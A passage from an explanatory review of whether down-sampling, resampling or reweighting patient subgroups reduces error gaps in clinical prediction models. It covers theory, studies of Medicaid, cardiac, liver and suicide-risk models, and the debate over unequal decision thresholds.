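As in the one-number example, the error splits into variance and bias. The variance is proportional to τ² and does not depend on β₀ or β₁. Part of the bias would exist even with a single subgroup, because the fitted model may not be able to fully represent the pattern. The rest comes from fitting one model to two patterns, and it depends on β₁ − β₀ and on the majority's share, π.

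The same formulas apply to down-sampling if we set π to 1/2 and multiply the number of patients by 2(1 − π), using the original π in that factor. When the majority makes up 90% of patients, down-sampling reduces 20 patients per estimated weight to four.

The appendix gives a version for ordinary linear regression. With fewer characteristics than patients, and uncorrelated characteristics scaled to a variance of 1, it can be rearranged as:

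minority's error = τ² × γ/(1 − γ) + D² × [π² + π(1 − π) × γ/(1 − γ)]

Here γ is the number of characteristics divided by the number of patients, and D² is the sum of the squared differences between β₀ and β₁. (The appendix also lists a term for the alignment of β₀ with the difference, but according to its derivation, that term vanishes when patients outnumber characteristics.) D corresponds to *d* in the hospital example and is the typical difference in expected outcome between a minority and a majority patient with the same characteristics. The D²π² part corresponds to 0.81*d*². The last part appears because the difference between the subgroups acts as extra noise when the model has no information about subgroup membership.

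With 200 minority and 1,800 majority patients and τ² = 1, the formula gives these ranges for the approach with the lowest minority error.

| Numbers to estimate | Pool everyone | Down-sample | Use minority data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average above) | *d* below 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.10 | above 0.10 |
| 10 weights | D below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.32 | above 0.32 |
| 100 weights | D below 0.76 | 0.76 to 1.41 | above 1.41 |

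The more a model has to estimate, the more accuracy it loses when data are discarded, and the more the subgroups must differ before down-sampling helps the minority. With 100 characteristics, the subgroups' expected outcomes would have to differ by about three-quarters of the noise's standard deviation, which is a very large difference between patients whose records look identical.

Maity and colleagues focused mainly on models with more weights than patients. They studied a random feature model, which resembles a two-layer neural network, except that the first layer keeps its random starting values and training changes only the output weights. When such a model has more weights than patients, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and they took the set with the smallest weights.

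In this regime, subsampling generally lowered the minority's error. It helped most when the majority was largest and when β₀ and β₁ pointed in very different directions. In the linear version, it lowered the error except when β₀ and β₁ were identical. In the random feature version, when β₀ and β₁ were similar but not identical, subsampling helped little, and in the largest models it did slight harm.

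Some of the plotted differences between subgroups are extreme. When the angle between β₀ and β₁ is 180°, every characteristic that raises the outcome in one subgroup lowers it by the same amount in the other. In one of the linear comparisons, this makes D about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. Real subgroups of patients are unlikely to differ so much. High creatinine, for example, is a bad sign in any patient. Small angles are more relevant to medicine, and subsampling helped least when the angle was small.

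### How well the assumptions fit hospital data

Whether a model has more weights than patients depends on the algorithm. The St Louis neural network had 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers alone, more than the number of patients. The logistic regression had dozens of predictors, so the linear formula above, with few characteristics per patient, describes it more closely. Developers of clinical models also usually stop training early or penalise large weights, so even a large network may never fit its training data perfectly.

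Stopping training early may favour the majority. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that when the minority contributes little to the total training error, the fully trained pooled model lies very close to a model trained on the majority alone. In an image dataset with a minority of about 3%, they trained a network on the majority and then continued training on the full dataset. The final weights differed from the majority-only weights by only 0.6%, but reaching them took about 469 further passes through the data. A pooled model that stops training too soon may therefore have learned little more than the majority's pattern. Down-sampling increases the minority's contribution to the training error, but longer training might achieve some of the same benefit without discarding any patients.

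In St Louis, the subgroups' characteristics were closer to identical when patients were divided by race than by sex, since most women had no match among the men. Maity and colleagues call identical characteristics the worst case for the minority, because if the characteristics differed, a large model could tell the subgroups apart and in effect model them separately.

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses the opposite situation, in which the subgroups share one pattern but differ in their characteristics. Assuming only that risk changes gradually with a single characteristic, it derives a lower limit on the worst-case error of even the best possible method. This limit depends on how much the subgroups' characteristics overlap. With 200 minority and 1,800 majority patients, the limit is the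 same as for 400 useful patients with no overlap, 1,200 with half overlap and 2,000 with full overlap.

Down-sampling always leaves 400 patients. This wastes little information when the subgroups barely overlap, because majority patients then provide almost none about the minority's risks, but it wastes a lot when the subgroups overlap heavily. "Optimal" here means that no method can guarantee a substantially lower error, so a flexible model trained on everyone would not necessarily do worse. Even with heavy overlap, the loss is limited in this analysis because the error falls with the cube root of the number of useful patients. Going from 400 to 2,000 useful patients lowers the error by about 40%.

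In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit for models that first convert each patient's data into an internal representation. They compared the representations of patients who have the same outcome but belong to different subgroups, using a distance from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance is at most ε, changing the subgroup mix can change a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε = 0.01 and overall accuracy falls by one point, neither subgroup's accuracy can change by more than three points.

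This is compatible with the benefits that Maity and colleagues found with identical characteristics, because the two conditions differ. Subgroups that look alike *among patients with the same outcome*, and have the same outcome rate, must have the same risk at every X. By the identity above, changing the mix then leaves the pattern unchanged. In the regression model, the subgroups' characteristics match overall, but the risks attached to them differ.

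A model trained on equal numbers of patients from each subgroup can still make larger errors in one of them. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-group regression theory to subgroups with different spreads in their characteristics and different amounts of noise. Even when the subgroups were equally large, a single model trained on both could have a wider error gap than two separate models would, and in some settings making the model bigger did not remove the gap. A suitable penalty on large weights, or stopping training at the right time, could reduce the widening.

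Maity and colleagues' theory covers a numerical outcome and squared error, but clinical models usually predict whether something will happen. A predicted risk can move closer to the true one without crossing the threshold, which leaves the error rates unchanged. In a small test with a yes-or-no outcome, they saw a different trend from the one in regression: larger models helped the minority when the angle between β₀ and β₁ was below 90° and harmed it when the angle was above 90°. The test varied model size, not subsampling, and they left the theory for yes-or-no outcomes open. Their result is a reason to expect that down-sampling can lower the minority's false negative rate, but it can't be used to predict by how much or in which hospitals.

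### Why aim for equal numbers?

Recent theory also undermines the usual choice of an equal split. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, considered a model whose training data contain too few minority cases compared with the population where people will use it. Their example is a risk model from academic medical centres whose data are 10% minority, intended for a region where the figure is 30%. They derived an upper limit on the expected error and found the minority weight that minimises it:

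best weight = (1 − s) × share in the target population + s × share in the training data

The number *s* lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the minority sample is small or the subgroups are similar, so the data need less correction in either case. If the subgroups have the same best model, *s* is 1 and the data need no correction.

They tested this on 2,000 simulated cases with 50 characteristics and a 10% minority, where the target population was half minority. The best minority weight was about 30%, which gave a log loss (a penalty for inaccurate predicted risks) of 0.542. Leaving the weights unchanged gave 0.551, and full correction to 50% gave 0.556, the worst of the three. These differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.04 between runs, but they are in the direction the formula predicts. The simulation changed the weights and kept every case, whereas down-sampling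 to an equal split would have left only 400 cases.

*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same kind of compromise for two subgroups that differ only in their average outcome. In its formula, the variance grows with the number of characteristics and shrinks with the number of patients, so full correction becomes optimal only as the dataset grows without limit. For the hospital example with *d* = 0.08 and equal concern for both subgroups, the formula gives a minority weight of 31%.

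Even with unlimited data, some unequal mixes of patients are nearly as accurate as an equal split. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 different mixes of four groups, each a combination of outcome and attribute. Tested on equal numbers from each group, the equal mix reached 92.1%, but a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%, and some of these were far from equal. The calculation leaves out the effect of having fewer cases, so if anything it overstates how well an equal split would perform. A hospital that would have to discard most of its majority patients to reach an equal split could keep many of them and lose little or no accuracy for the minority.

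## What have other studies of patient records found when they balanced subgroup sizes?

Other studies that balanced subgroup sizes report mixed results. In one heart dataset, the share of ill women whom the model missed fell from 25% to 5%. In another, the share of women's deaths that the model missed rose from 36% to 85%. Few of these studies discarded majority patients at random, as Tripathi and colleagues did. Most duplicated minority patients or generated artificial ones. Several also changed the set of patients used to test the model, so some of the before-and-after figures compare different people.

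### Discarding White patients in Medicaid records

The Medicaid study by Patel and colleagues is the most similar to the St Louis experiment. Their best model, built from boosted trees, predicted whether a patient would visit an emergency department for a non-emergency or have a hospital stay that good primary care might have prevented. The model flagged very few people, so its false negative rates (FNRs) were high for everyone.

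| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR before down-sampling | 91.1% | 90.3% | 93.5% | 93.7% |

Among patients who had such a visit, the model caught 8.9% of White patients but only 6.5% of Hispanic patients, so White patients were over a third more likely to be caught. The gaps look small when compared with miss rates above 90%. The model already did slightly better for Black patients than for White patients.

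After down-sampling White patients, the team saw the same pattern with smaller differences, including those between White and Hispanic patients and between White and other patients. The figures are in the supplement. The article does not report whether the model caught more Hispanic patients or fewer White ones.

This study had far more data than any other study that discarded patients. Its sample of 10 million people included about 4.2 million White patients, and cutting them to the number of Hispanic patients would still leave about 1.1 million. The loss of data should therefore have had almost no effect on the error rates, and any change in them probably came from the new mix of patients. The model also had race as an input, and boosted trees can learn that a characteristic's effect differs by race, which may be why the change was modest.

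When there are several minority subgroups, making subgroups "equal in size" can mean different things. Black patients made up 17% of the records, Hispanic patients 11% and multiracial patients 0.2%, while 24% had no race on record. A developer who cut every subgroup to the size of the smallest would discard nearly all the records.

### Matching men to women in an aneurysm study

Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, discarded men from a much smaller dataset of scans and records for 159 women and 378 men. They predicted whether an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst, would stay stable or end in repair or rupture. Repair or rupture occurred in 36 of the women and 65 of the men.

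The team equalised the numbers by matching men to women on aneurysm diameter. This differs from discarding men at random because men's aneurysms were larger on average (4.8 cm versus 4.4 cm), so matching tends to remove the men with the largest ones. Surgeons decide on repair mainly by diameter, and repair was part of the outcome, so the matched men probably had a different outcome rate from the full group of men. The team also tested the equal-size model on matched patients. Their algorithm, RUSBoost, separately discards patients with the more common outcome during training, so the study down-sampled by both sex and outcome.

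Kerr and colleagues concluded that training on equal numbers of women and men improved predictions for women without making them worse for men. But they report two different sets of results by sex for what appears to be the same all-patient model, and they don't explain the difference. The model appears to be the same because the overall AUROCs (the measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk) are almost identical in both places. The results below are averaged over the five random splits of the data.

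| Model | Women's AUROC | Women's accuracy | Men's AUROC | Men's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, reported next to the equal-size model | 0.67 | 79.9% | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| All patients, reported next to the single-sex models | 0.80 | 85.6% | 0.72 | 72.2% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.78 | 83.8% | 0.71 | 75.8% |

Equal numbers raised women's AUROC by 0.11 compared with the first row but lowered it by 0.02 compared with the second. Men's accuracy fell by about four percentage points even in the comparison that the team used. The study is weak evidence in either direction. It reports no FNR, and each test set would have included only about seven women whose aneurysm ended in repair or rupture, so one more missed case would have raised the women's FNR by 14 points.

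### Adding artificial women to heart disease data

The most dramatic results come from Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*. They trained random forests on two public datasets in which women were the minority, one for predicting death in patients with heart failure and the other for detecting coronary artery disease. They repeated the training and testing 100 times and flagged patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more.

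| | Heart failure, original | Heart failure, balanced | Coronary disease, original | Coronary disease, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 209 | 272 | 522 | 715 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 84.2% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Women's accuracy | 83.2% | 78.4% | 85.5% | 89.7% |
| Men's accuracy | 84.8% | 73.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Women's FNR | 36.0% | 85.3% | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Men's FNR | 28.5% | 67.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

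The datasets were small, so the team balanced the training sets by adding artificial records of women instead of discarding men. The balanced sets are therefore larger than the originals. The team used SMOTE, which creates each artificial record by combining the values of two similar real patients. The heart failure data cover 194 men and 105 women. A 70% share for training gives about 136 men and 73 women, so balancing added about 63 artificial records.

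These figures are for models that included sex among the predictors. The team also tried three other sets of predictors. In the heart failure data, balancing widened women's disadvantage in FNR with three of the four sets. In the coronary data, balancing reversed the gap with all four sets, leaving men with the higher FNR.

Sex balance is unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse in the heart failure models. The team also trained a model on 136 men alone, about as many as in the original training set, and it missed 65% of men's deaths, compared with 28% for the original model. Removing 73 women from the training data could hardly more than double the men's FNR. Something else probably differed between the original run and the others, such as the predictors or the model's settings.

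The test patients seem to have changed too. A subgroup's overall error depends on its outcome rate:

share of wrong predictions = outcome rate × FNR + (1 − outcome rate) × FPR

About 32% of the real women in the heart failure data died. If the model missed 85% of those deaths, that alone would make 28% of its predictions for women wrong, but only 22% were wrong. The women in the balanced tests must therefore have had a lower death rate, about 22% based on the formula and the reported sex gap in false positive rate (FPR). Random splits of the real women would have kept the average near 32%, so the test sets almost certainly included artificial women.

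The same calculation for coronary disease requires assuming a disease rate for the men. If between 30% and 60% of them had the disease, then about 21–27% of the women in the original tests had it, compared with 46–55% in the balanced tests. Women's FNR therefore fell from 25% to 5% while their disease rate roughly doubled. Artificial test patients can also be unusually easy to classify, because each one's values may lie between those of two women in the training data.

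### The same method in liver disease

An earlier paper, *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (Straw and Wu, 2022), shows how much this way of balancing can change the outcome rate. It used 583 patient records from India, 416 of them from people with liver disease. Straw and Wu first applied SMOTE to even out the numbers of patients with and without disease, then applied it again to even out the numbers of male and female patients.

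| Dataset | Women | Women with disease | Men | Men with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 142 | 65% | 441 | 73% |
| After balancing the outcome | 237 | 39% | 595 | 54% |
| After balancing sex as well | 595 | 31% | 595 | 54% |

Only 142 of the final 595 women were real. Most of the artificial women had no disease, so adding them lowered the disease rate among women, though the step was supposed to change only their number. Straw and Wu then split this dataset into training and test patients, according to the procedure the paper describes, which would again put artificial women in the test set.

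Women had a higher false negative rate (FNR) than men with all four algorithms before balancing, although the difference for the support vector machine could have been due to chance. Balancing had no consistent effect on the gap.

| Algorithm | Women's FNR minus men's, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 points | 12.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 points | 29.2 points |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 points | 19.8 points |
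| Support vector machine | 2.6 points | −4.6 points |

Accuracy rose in all four models. In logistic regression, it rose from 73.3% to 77.7% for women and from 70.5% to 71.4% for men, which Straw and Wu singled out as a sign that helping the smaller group need not harm the larger one. But the FNR gap in that model widened by five points. Accuracy can rise while a model misses many ill women because fewer of the women in the balanced data are ill, and a model that rarely flags women will be right about most of them.

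### Equal patients or equal cases at Vanderbilt

Li and colleagues (2023) compared two resampling methods for predicting cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, using the records of 109,490 people at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The first method made the subgroups equal in size. The second changed the proportion of people with the outcome. Tseng and colleagues explain that it repeated only the records of *cases* in the disadvantaged subgroup, such as women who had cardiovascular disease, and not those of women without it.

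Equalising the sizes did not consistently reduce bias, which is unsurprising given the makeup of the data. The models missed a larger share of women's cases than of men's, but women were already 64.5% of the patients, so equalising the sexes would reduce their share of the data to half. The racial imbalance was large, with 86.3% White and 13.7% Black patients, but the average difference in FNR by race was small, ranging from about zero to 1.8 percentage points across the machine-learning models. The data therefore could not show whether down-sampling helps in the case it is meant for, where a small subgroup has a clearly higher FNR.

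Repeating cases did narrow the gap by sex. In logistic regression, women's false negative rate had been 13.6 points higher than men's, and the difference fell to 2.7 points. The model had flagged men 59% more often than women, which fell to 15% more often. Accuracy fell slightly in many of the models, and the racial gap did not shrink reliably. In the deep-learning model, both methods reduced the racial differences, but the reductions could have been due to chance.

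The narrower sex gap shows how strongly a model's errors respond to the outcome rate in its training data, which can be adjusted separately from the number of patients. Tseng and colleagues warn that if a subgroup has few cases, repeating them can make the model fit the peculiarities of those few people. They add that the study gives no significance tests for the improvement by sex, and that nobody has checked the improvement at a second hospital.

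### Balanced batches in large hospital databases

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used records from 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford and from two intensive-care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of a week or longer, and readmission within 30 days.

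Their models were mainly neural networks, trained on batches of 512 patients at a time. In the balanced version, each batch contained equal numbers from each subgroup. Black patients, for example, made up 4% of the Stanford data but a fifth of every batch when the team balanced by race. This evens out the subgroups' influence without permanently discarding any patients, so it should do less harm than down-sampling. Cutting every racial group at Stanford to the number of Black patients would have removed about 80% of the data. The team chose settings such as the number of layers using the average error over all patients for ordinary training, but the average error across subgroups for balanced batches.

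Balancing batches by race, sex or age generally brought no improvement over ordinary training on everyone. The main exception was calibration for Black patients in the Stanford model of hospital deaths. Their average calibration error, the typical distance between predicted and observed risk, fell from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.3, a worthwhile change when only 2% of patients die. But the team compared 13 subgroups on three measures for that outcome alone, so one or two apparent improvements could easily arise by chance.

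The Stanford models had no obvious racial gap in ranking to begin with, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.80 for White patients. Pfohl and colleagues did not report FNRs. They caution that their flexible models and large datasets could hide benefits that appear with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding patients instead of removing them. Using intensive-care records, they trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group. Across 12 hospitals, they found no significant relationship between the change in a group's share of the data and the change in accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding patients from any other hospital improved accuracy for White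 and Black patients but reduced it for those recorded as "Other".

Each hospital had only 400 test patients, so a group making up a tenth of them would have 40 people, and the study could have missed a modest benefit. The added patients also came from hospitals with different practices. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was closely related to the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 10% of a group in which 20% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group.

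### How often researchers omit the comparison

Reviews of the field report much better results than these individual studies. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Nine used resampling or reweighting, and all nine reported that it worked. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, reviewed models built from health records. Of the 15 studies that tried to reduce bias, 11 changed the data before training, with resampling and reweighting among the main methods. Twelve of the 15 reported better results.

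These counts are poor evidence that balancing works. Gadhoumi and colleagues counted a method as effective if its developers said it was, and the studies shared no definition or threshold for success. The reviewers suspect that researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. None of the 35 studies had tested a method in actual care.

Some studies did not train a model without balancing for comparison. Of the 16 studies that Tseng and colleagues reviewed, two resampled patients by sex or race, the Vanderbilt study and the knee osteoarthritis study. The osteoarthritis study cut 187 men to 144 but did not compare the result with a model trained without down-sampling, so we can't tell how, if at all, dropping 43 men affected the model's performance for women. Often, studies report no results by subgroup at all. Of the 60 papers on machine learning for heart disease that Straw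 and colleagues read, only three reported sex differences in performance.

### Which differences could explain the mixed results?

| Study | How the researchers balanced | Result for the disadvantaged subgroup | Result for the other subgroup | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Medicaid | Discarded White patients | Gap narrowed for Hispanic and other patients | White patients' change not given in the article | Nothing reported |
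| Kerr and colleagues, aneurysm | Matched men to women by diameter | Women's AUROC 0.67 or 0.80 → 0.78 | Men's AUROC 0.64 or 0.72 → 0.71 | Men's characteristics, test patients |
| Straw and colleagues, heart failure | Added artificial women | Women's FNR 36% → 85% | Men's FNR 28% → 67% | Women's death rate in the test data fell |
| Straw and colleagues, coronary disease | Added artificial women | Women's FNR 25% → 5% | Men's FNR 13% → 12% | Women's disease rate in the test data rose |
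| Straw and Wu, liver disease | Added artificial women | FNR gap narrowed, widened, reversed or stayed, by algorithm | Men's FNR not in the main tables | Women's disease rate fell |
| Li and colleagues, cardiovascular | Equalised subgroup sizes | No consistent change | No consistent change | Women were already the majority |
| Li and colleagues, cardiovascular | Repeated women's cases | FNR gap 13.6 → 2.7 points | Men's own FNR not given in the review | Women's outcome rate in training rose |
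| Pfohl and colleagues, hospital databases | Balanced each training batch | Mostly no gain; better calibration for Black patients in one task | Mostly no gain | How the team chose the models' settings |

Of the differences between these results, the change in women's outcome rate best fits the pattern. The models missed fewer women relative to men when balancing raised the share of women with the outcome, as in the coronary data and with the repeated cases at Vanderbilt. Women's disadvantage grew when balancing lowered that share, as in the heart failure data and in logistic regression for liver disease. A model trained on a larger share of cases in a subgroup tends to predict higher risks for it, so more of its patients cross a fixed threshold. The random forest for liver disease is an exception, since women's disadvantage shrank even though their disease rate had fallen. Discarding records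 at random leaves each subgroup's outcome rate roughly unchanged, so neither the best nor the worst of these results is a good guide to the effect of down-sampling.

The effect of balancing also depends on the gap between subgroups beforehand. The Vanderbilt and Stanford models and the surgical models in St Louis performed about equally well for Black and White patients before balancing, and at Vanderbilt the larger subgroup had the higher FNR. Balancing therefore had little to correct in those comparisons.

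Dataset size probably explains some of the remaining variation. The Medicaid team could discard millions of White patients and still have plenty of data. The aneurysm team was left with a few hundred people, and the heart failure team began with 299. In datasets that small, the choice of test patients alone can change a subgroup's FNR by ten points or more. Across the 100 runs on the original heart failure data, the standard deviation of the women's FNR was 17 points.

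## How do outcome rates and decision thresholds change the result?

Balancing had its largest effects on women's false negative rate (FNR) in studies where it also changed the share of women who were ill. Raising every predicted risk has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold. The FNR falls and the false positive rate (FPR) rises, even if the model is no better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. Down-sampling can shift predicted risks in this way when outcome rates differ between subgroups, and resampling by outcome shifts them much more.

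### A shift in every predicted risk

Suppose that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the risk is 8% in the minority and 4% in the majority, and a fifth of these patients belong to the minority. A model that ignores subgroup predicts 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 4% = 4.8% for all of them. If the majority is down-sampled until the two subgroups are equal in number, the model predicts 6%. With a threshold of 5%, it flags none of these patients before down-sampling and all of them, in both subgroups, afterward. The hospital could have flagged the same patients by keeping all its data and lowering the threshold to 4%.

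If the predicted odds rise by about the same factor for everyone, the AUROC stays the same, while both subgroups get a lower FNR and a higher FPR. When the minority has the *lower* outcome rate, down-sampling the majority reduces the predicted risks instead, and the model misses more minority patients. In both cases, the two subgroups' FNRs move in the same direction, so this shift alone can't explain the St Louis result, in which they moved in opposite directions.

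If the model makes full use of subgroup as an input, down-sampling doesn't shift its predictions, so any error gap that comes from the subgroups' outcome rates remains.

### Suicide deaths after emergency visits

In *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022) deliberately changed the outcome rates. They predicted death by suicide from the record of a single emergency department visit, using 35.4 million California records from 2009 to 2012. Of every 100,000 records of White patients, 161 belonged to someone who died by suicide by the end of 2013. The figure was 62 for Asian patients, 48 for Hispanic patients and 47 for Black patients. The team trained no models for Native American patients, whose rate was 210, because only 264 of their records belonged to someone who died by suicide.

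The team compared three ways of building the training data:

- **Blind** discards patients without the outcome until half of the records have it, and ignores race.
- **Separate** does the same within each racial group and trains one model per group.
- **Equity** draws 7,500 records, with replacement, from each of the eight combinations of group and outcome, and trains one model on all 60,000.

The researchers kept the test data in its natural proportions, set the thresholds so that specificity in the training data was about 76%, and averaged the results over ten random draws. The table shows their logistic regression results, with sensitivity and specificity converted to FNR and FPR.

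| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, Blind | 57% | 70% | 68% | 24% |
| FNR, Separate | 31% | 44% | 37% | 42% |
| FNR, Equity | 42% | 48% | 37% | 39% |
| FPR, Blind | 9% | 7% | 6% | 43% |
| FPR, Separate | 34% | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| FPR, Equity | 21% | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| AUROC, Blind | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, Separate | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, Equity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

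With the Equity method, the model missed far fewer of the Black patients who died, but it wrongly flagged three times as many of those who survived. Among White patients, it missed more of those who died and wrongly flagged fewer of those who survived. The method did not improve the ranking of patients. Across four algorithms and four racial groups, the AUROC under Equity was lower than under Blind in ten cases, the same in five and higher in one, and no change exceeded 0.02.

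If the logistic regression's error rates are applied to the whole dataset, the Blind model would flag about 66% of the records of patients who died by suicide and the Equity model about 61%, with an overall FPR of 25% or 26%. The Equity model would flag fewer because more than three-quarters of those records belong to White patients, whose FNR rose.

### Why the Equity method works

*Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (Bhat, Reeves and Goldman-Mellor, 2021), a companion paper that used a larger extract of the same records, analysed the method mathematically. Its logistic regression included race as a predictor. After Blind resampling, the predicted log-odds were 1.18 higher for White patients than for otherwise similar Black patients, which made their odds about 3.3 times as high. After Equity resampling, the difference in log-odds was 0.05, and the odds were 1.05 times as high.

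The first figure, which Bhat and colleagues interpret as overreliance on race, roughly matches the difference in recorded suicide rates. The rate in these data was 133 per 100,000 records for White patients and 39 for Black patients, a ratio of 3.4. A shortage of Black patients was not the main problem, and discarding White patients at random would have left their rate at 133 and changed the coefficients little.

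Equity resampling removes the difference because half of every group in the training data has the outcome, so race alone no longer predicts the outcome. The paper proves this for naive Bayes. For logistic regression, it shows that the race coefficients become equal in large samples if the other characteristics are unrelated to race.

It also shows that resampling is unnecessary for this purpose. In logistic regression, changing the share of a group's patients who have the outcome is equivalent to adding a constant to that group's log-odds. Adding a constant flags the same patients as changing the group's threshold. In simulations with 50,000 patients, adjusting the constants directly equalised the groups' odds about as well as resampling and retraining did.

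### Converting the scores back to risks

The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Suppose the developer keeps every patient with the outcome and a random fraction *s* of those without it. Among patients whose true risk is *r*, a share *r* have the outcome and all of them stay. A share 1 − *r* do not, and *s*(1 − *r*) of them stay. The model therefore learns the score

p = r / (r + s(1 − r))

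Solving for *r* gives the correction:

true risk = s·p / (s·p + 1 − p)

Dal Pozzolo et al. derived this formula for undersampled data in 2015. It multiplies every patient's odds by *s*. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that the formula is exact only if the model fits its resampled training data perfectly, because it does not correct the model's other errors. The formula also fails for SMOTE, according to Liu (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, because adding artificial patients changes both the number of patients with the outcome and the distribution of their characteristics.

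To balance the outcome 1:1 in a group with outcome rate *q*, the developer must keep a fraction *s* = q/(1 − q) of the patients without the outcome. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true risk of exactly *q*, which is 1% in a group with a 1% outcome rate (*s* = 1/99) and 4% in a group with a 4% rate (*s* = 4/96). The score can differ in meaning this way only if the model can distinguish the groups, either by race itself or by characteristics that act as proxies for it. Otherwise, similar patients from both groups get the same score, which reflects a blend of the two groups' risks.

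In a hypothetical example of the effect on error rates, the recorded characteristics are equally informative in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76, and the log-odds follow bell curves with the same spread.

| | Group with a 1% outcome rate | Group with a 4% outcome rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at a true risk of 2% | Score 0.67; FNR 58%, FPR 11% | Score 0.33; FNR 11%, FPR 58% |
| Flag at a score of 0.5 | Risk 1%; FNR 31%, FPR 31% | Risk 4%; FNR 31%, FPR 31% |

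In the first row, the model is perfectly calibrated and equally informative about both groups, yet it misses 58% of cases in one and 11% in the other, entirely because their outcome rates differ. Real models show similar gaps. The model in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, developed on Jordanian health records, had acceptable calibration in both sexes. At one threshold, it missed 24% of women's cases and 10% of men's, and wrongly flagged 20% of women and 51% of men.

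### Should the risk thresholds be unequal?

The second row of the table equalises the error rates by treating patients with the same risk differently. For example, a patient with a 3% risk is flagged in the first group but not in the second. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) sets out the general result that if outcome rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the groups can't have equal FNRs, FPRs and predictive values all at once.

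The main argument against unequal thresholds is that they lead to worse decisions. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that if the risks are calibrated in every group, the same threshold minimizes expected loss in each group, and it depends only on how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. A 2% threshold implies that one missed case is as harmful as 49 false alarms. At that ratio, with 10,000 patients in each hypothetical group, moving from the first row to the second is equivalent to catching 36 fewer cases out of 500.

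Unequal thresholds can also harm the group they are meant to protect. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects that equalising FPRs forces a lower threshold on the group with the lower outcome rate, regardless of that group's interests. If flagged patients undergo an invasive test, more low-risk members of that group will have it for little benefit. A flag also becomes less informative for that group. In a worked example with outcome rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that equalising the error rates reduces the share of flagged people in the lower-rate group who have the outcome, from 68.5% to 53.9%, and reduces overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

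The case for unequal thresholds is stronger when a flag brings help and does little harm. Reeves and colleagues had in mind a flag that would prompt a phone call after the patient goes home. Under the Blind model, 70% of the Black patients who later died would not have received a call. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that if equal error rates mean that the groups suffer equal harm on average, fairness does not also require a score to mean the same thing in each group. It makes an exception for cases where people use the score to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to have an operation.

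Limited capacity can also force a clinic to raise the threshold for some patients, because it can't treat everyone above the ideal one. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests keeping the thresholds of the worst-served groups closer to the ideal, even if this somewhat reduces the total benefit.

The recorded outcome rates may also be wrong. *Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* concludes that misclassification of Black suicides is endemic, and *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* reports that suspected suicides filed as "undetermined" disproportionately involve minorities. A model calibrated to these records will underestimate Black patients' risk. This supports raising their predicted risks, but only by enough to correct for the under-recording.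 Equity resampling in effect assumes that all groups have the same rate, which would be true of Black and White patients only if recording errors explained the entire threefold difference in their recorded rates.

### What outcome resampling does to predicted risks

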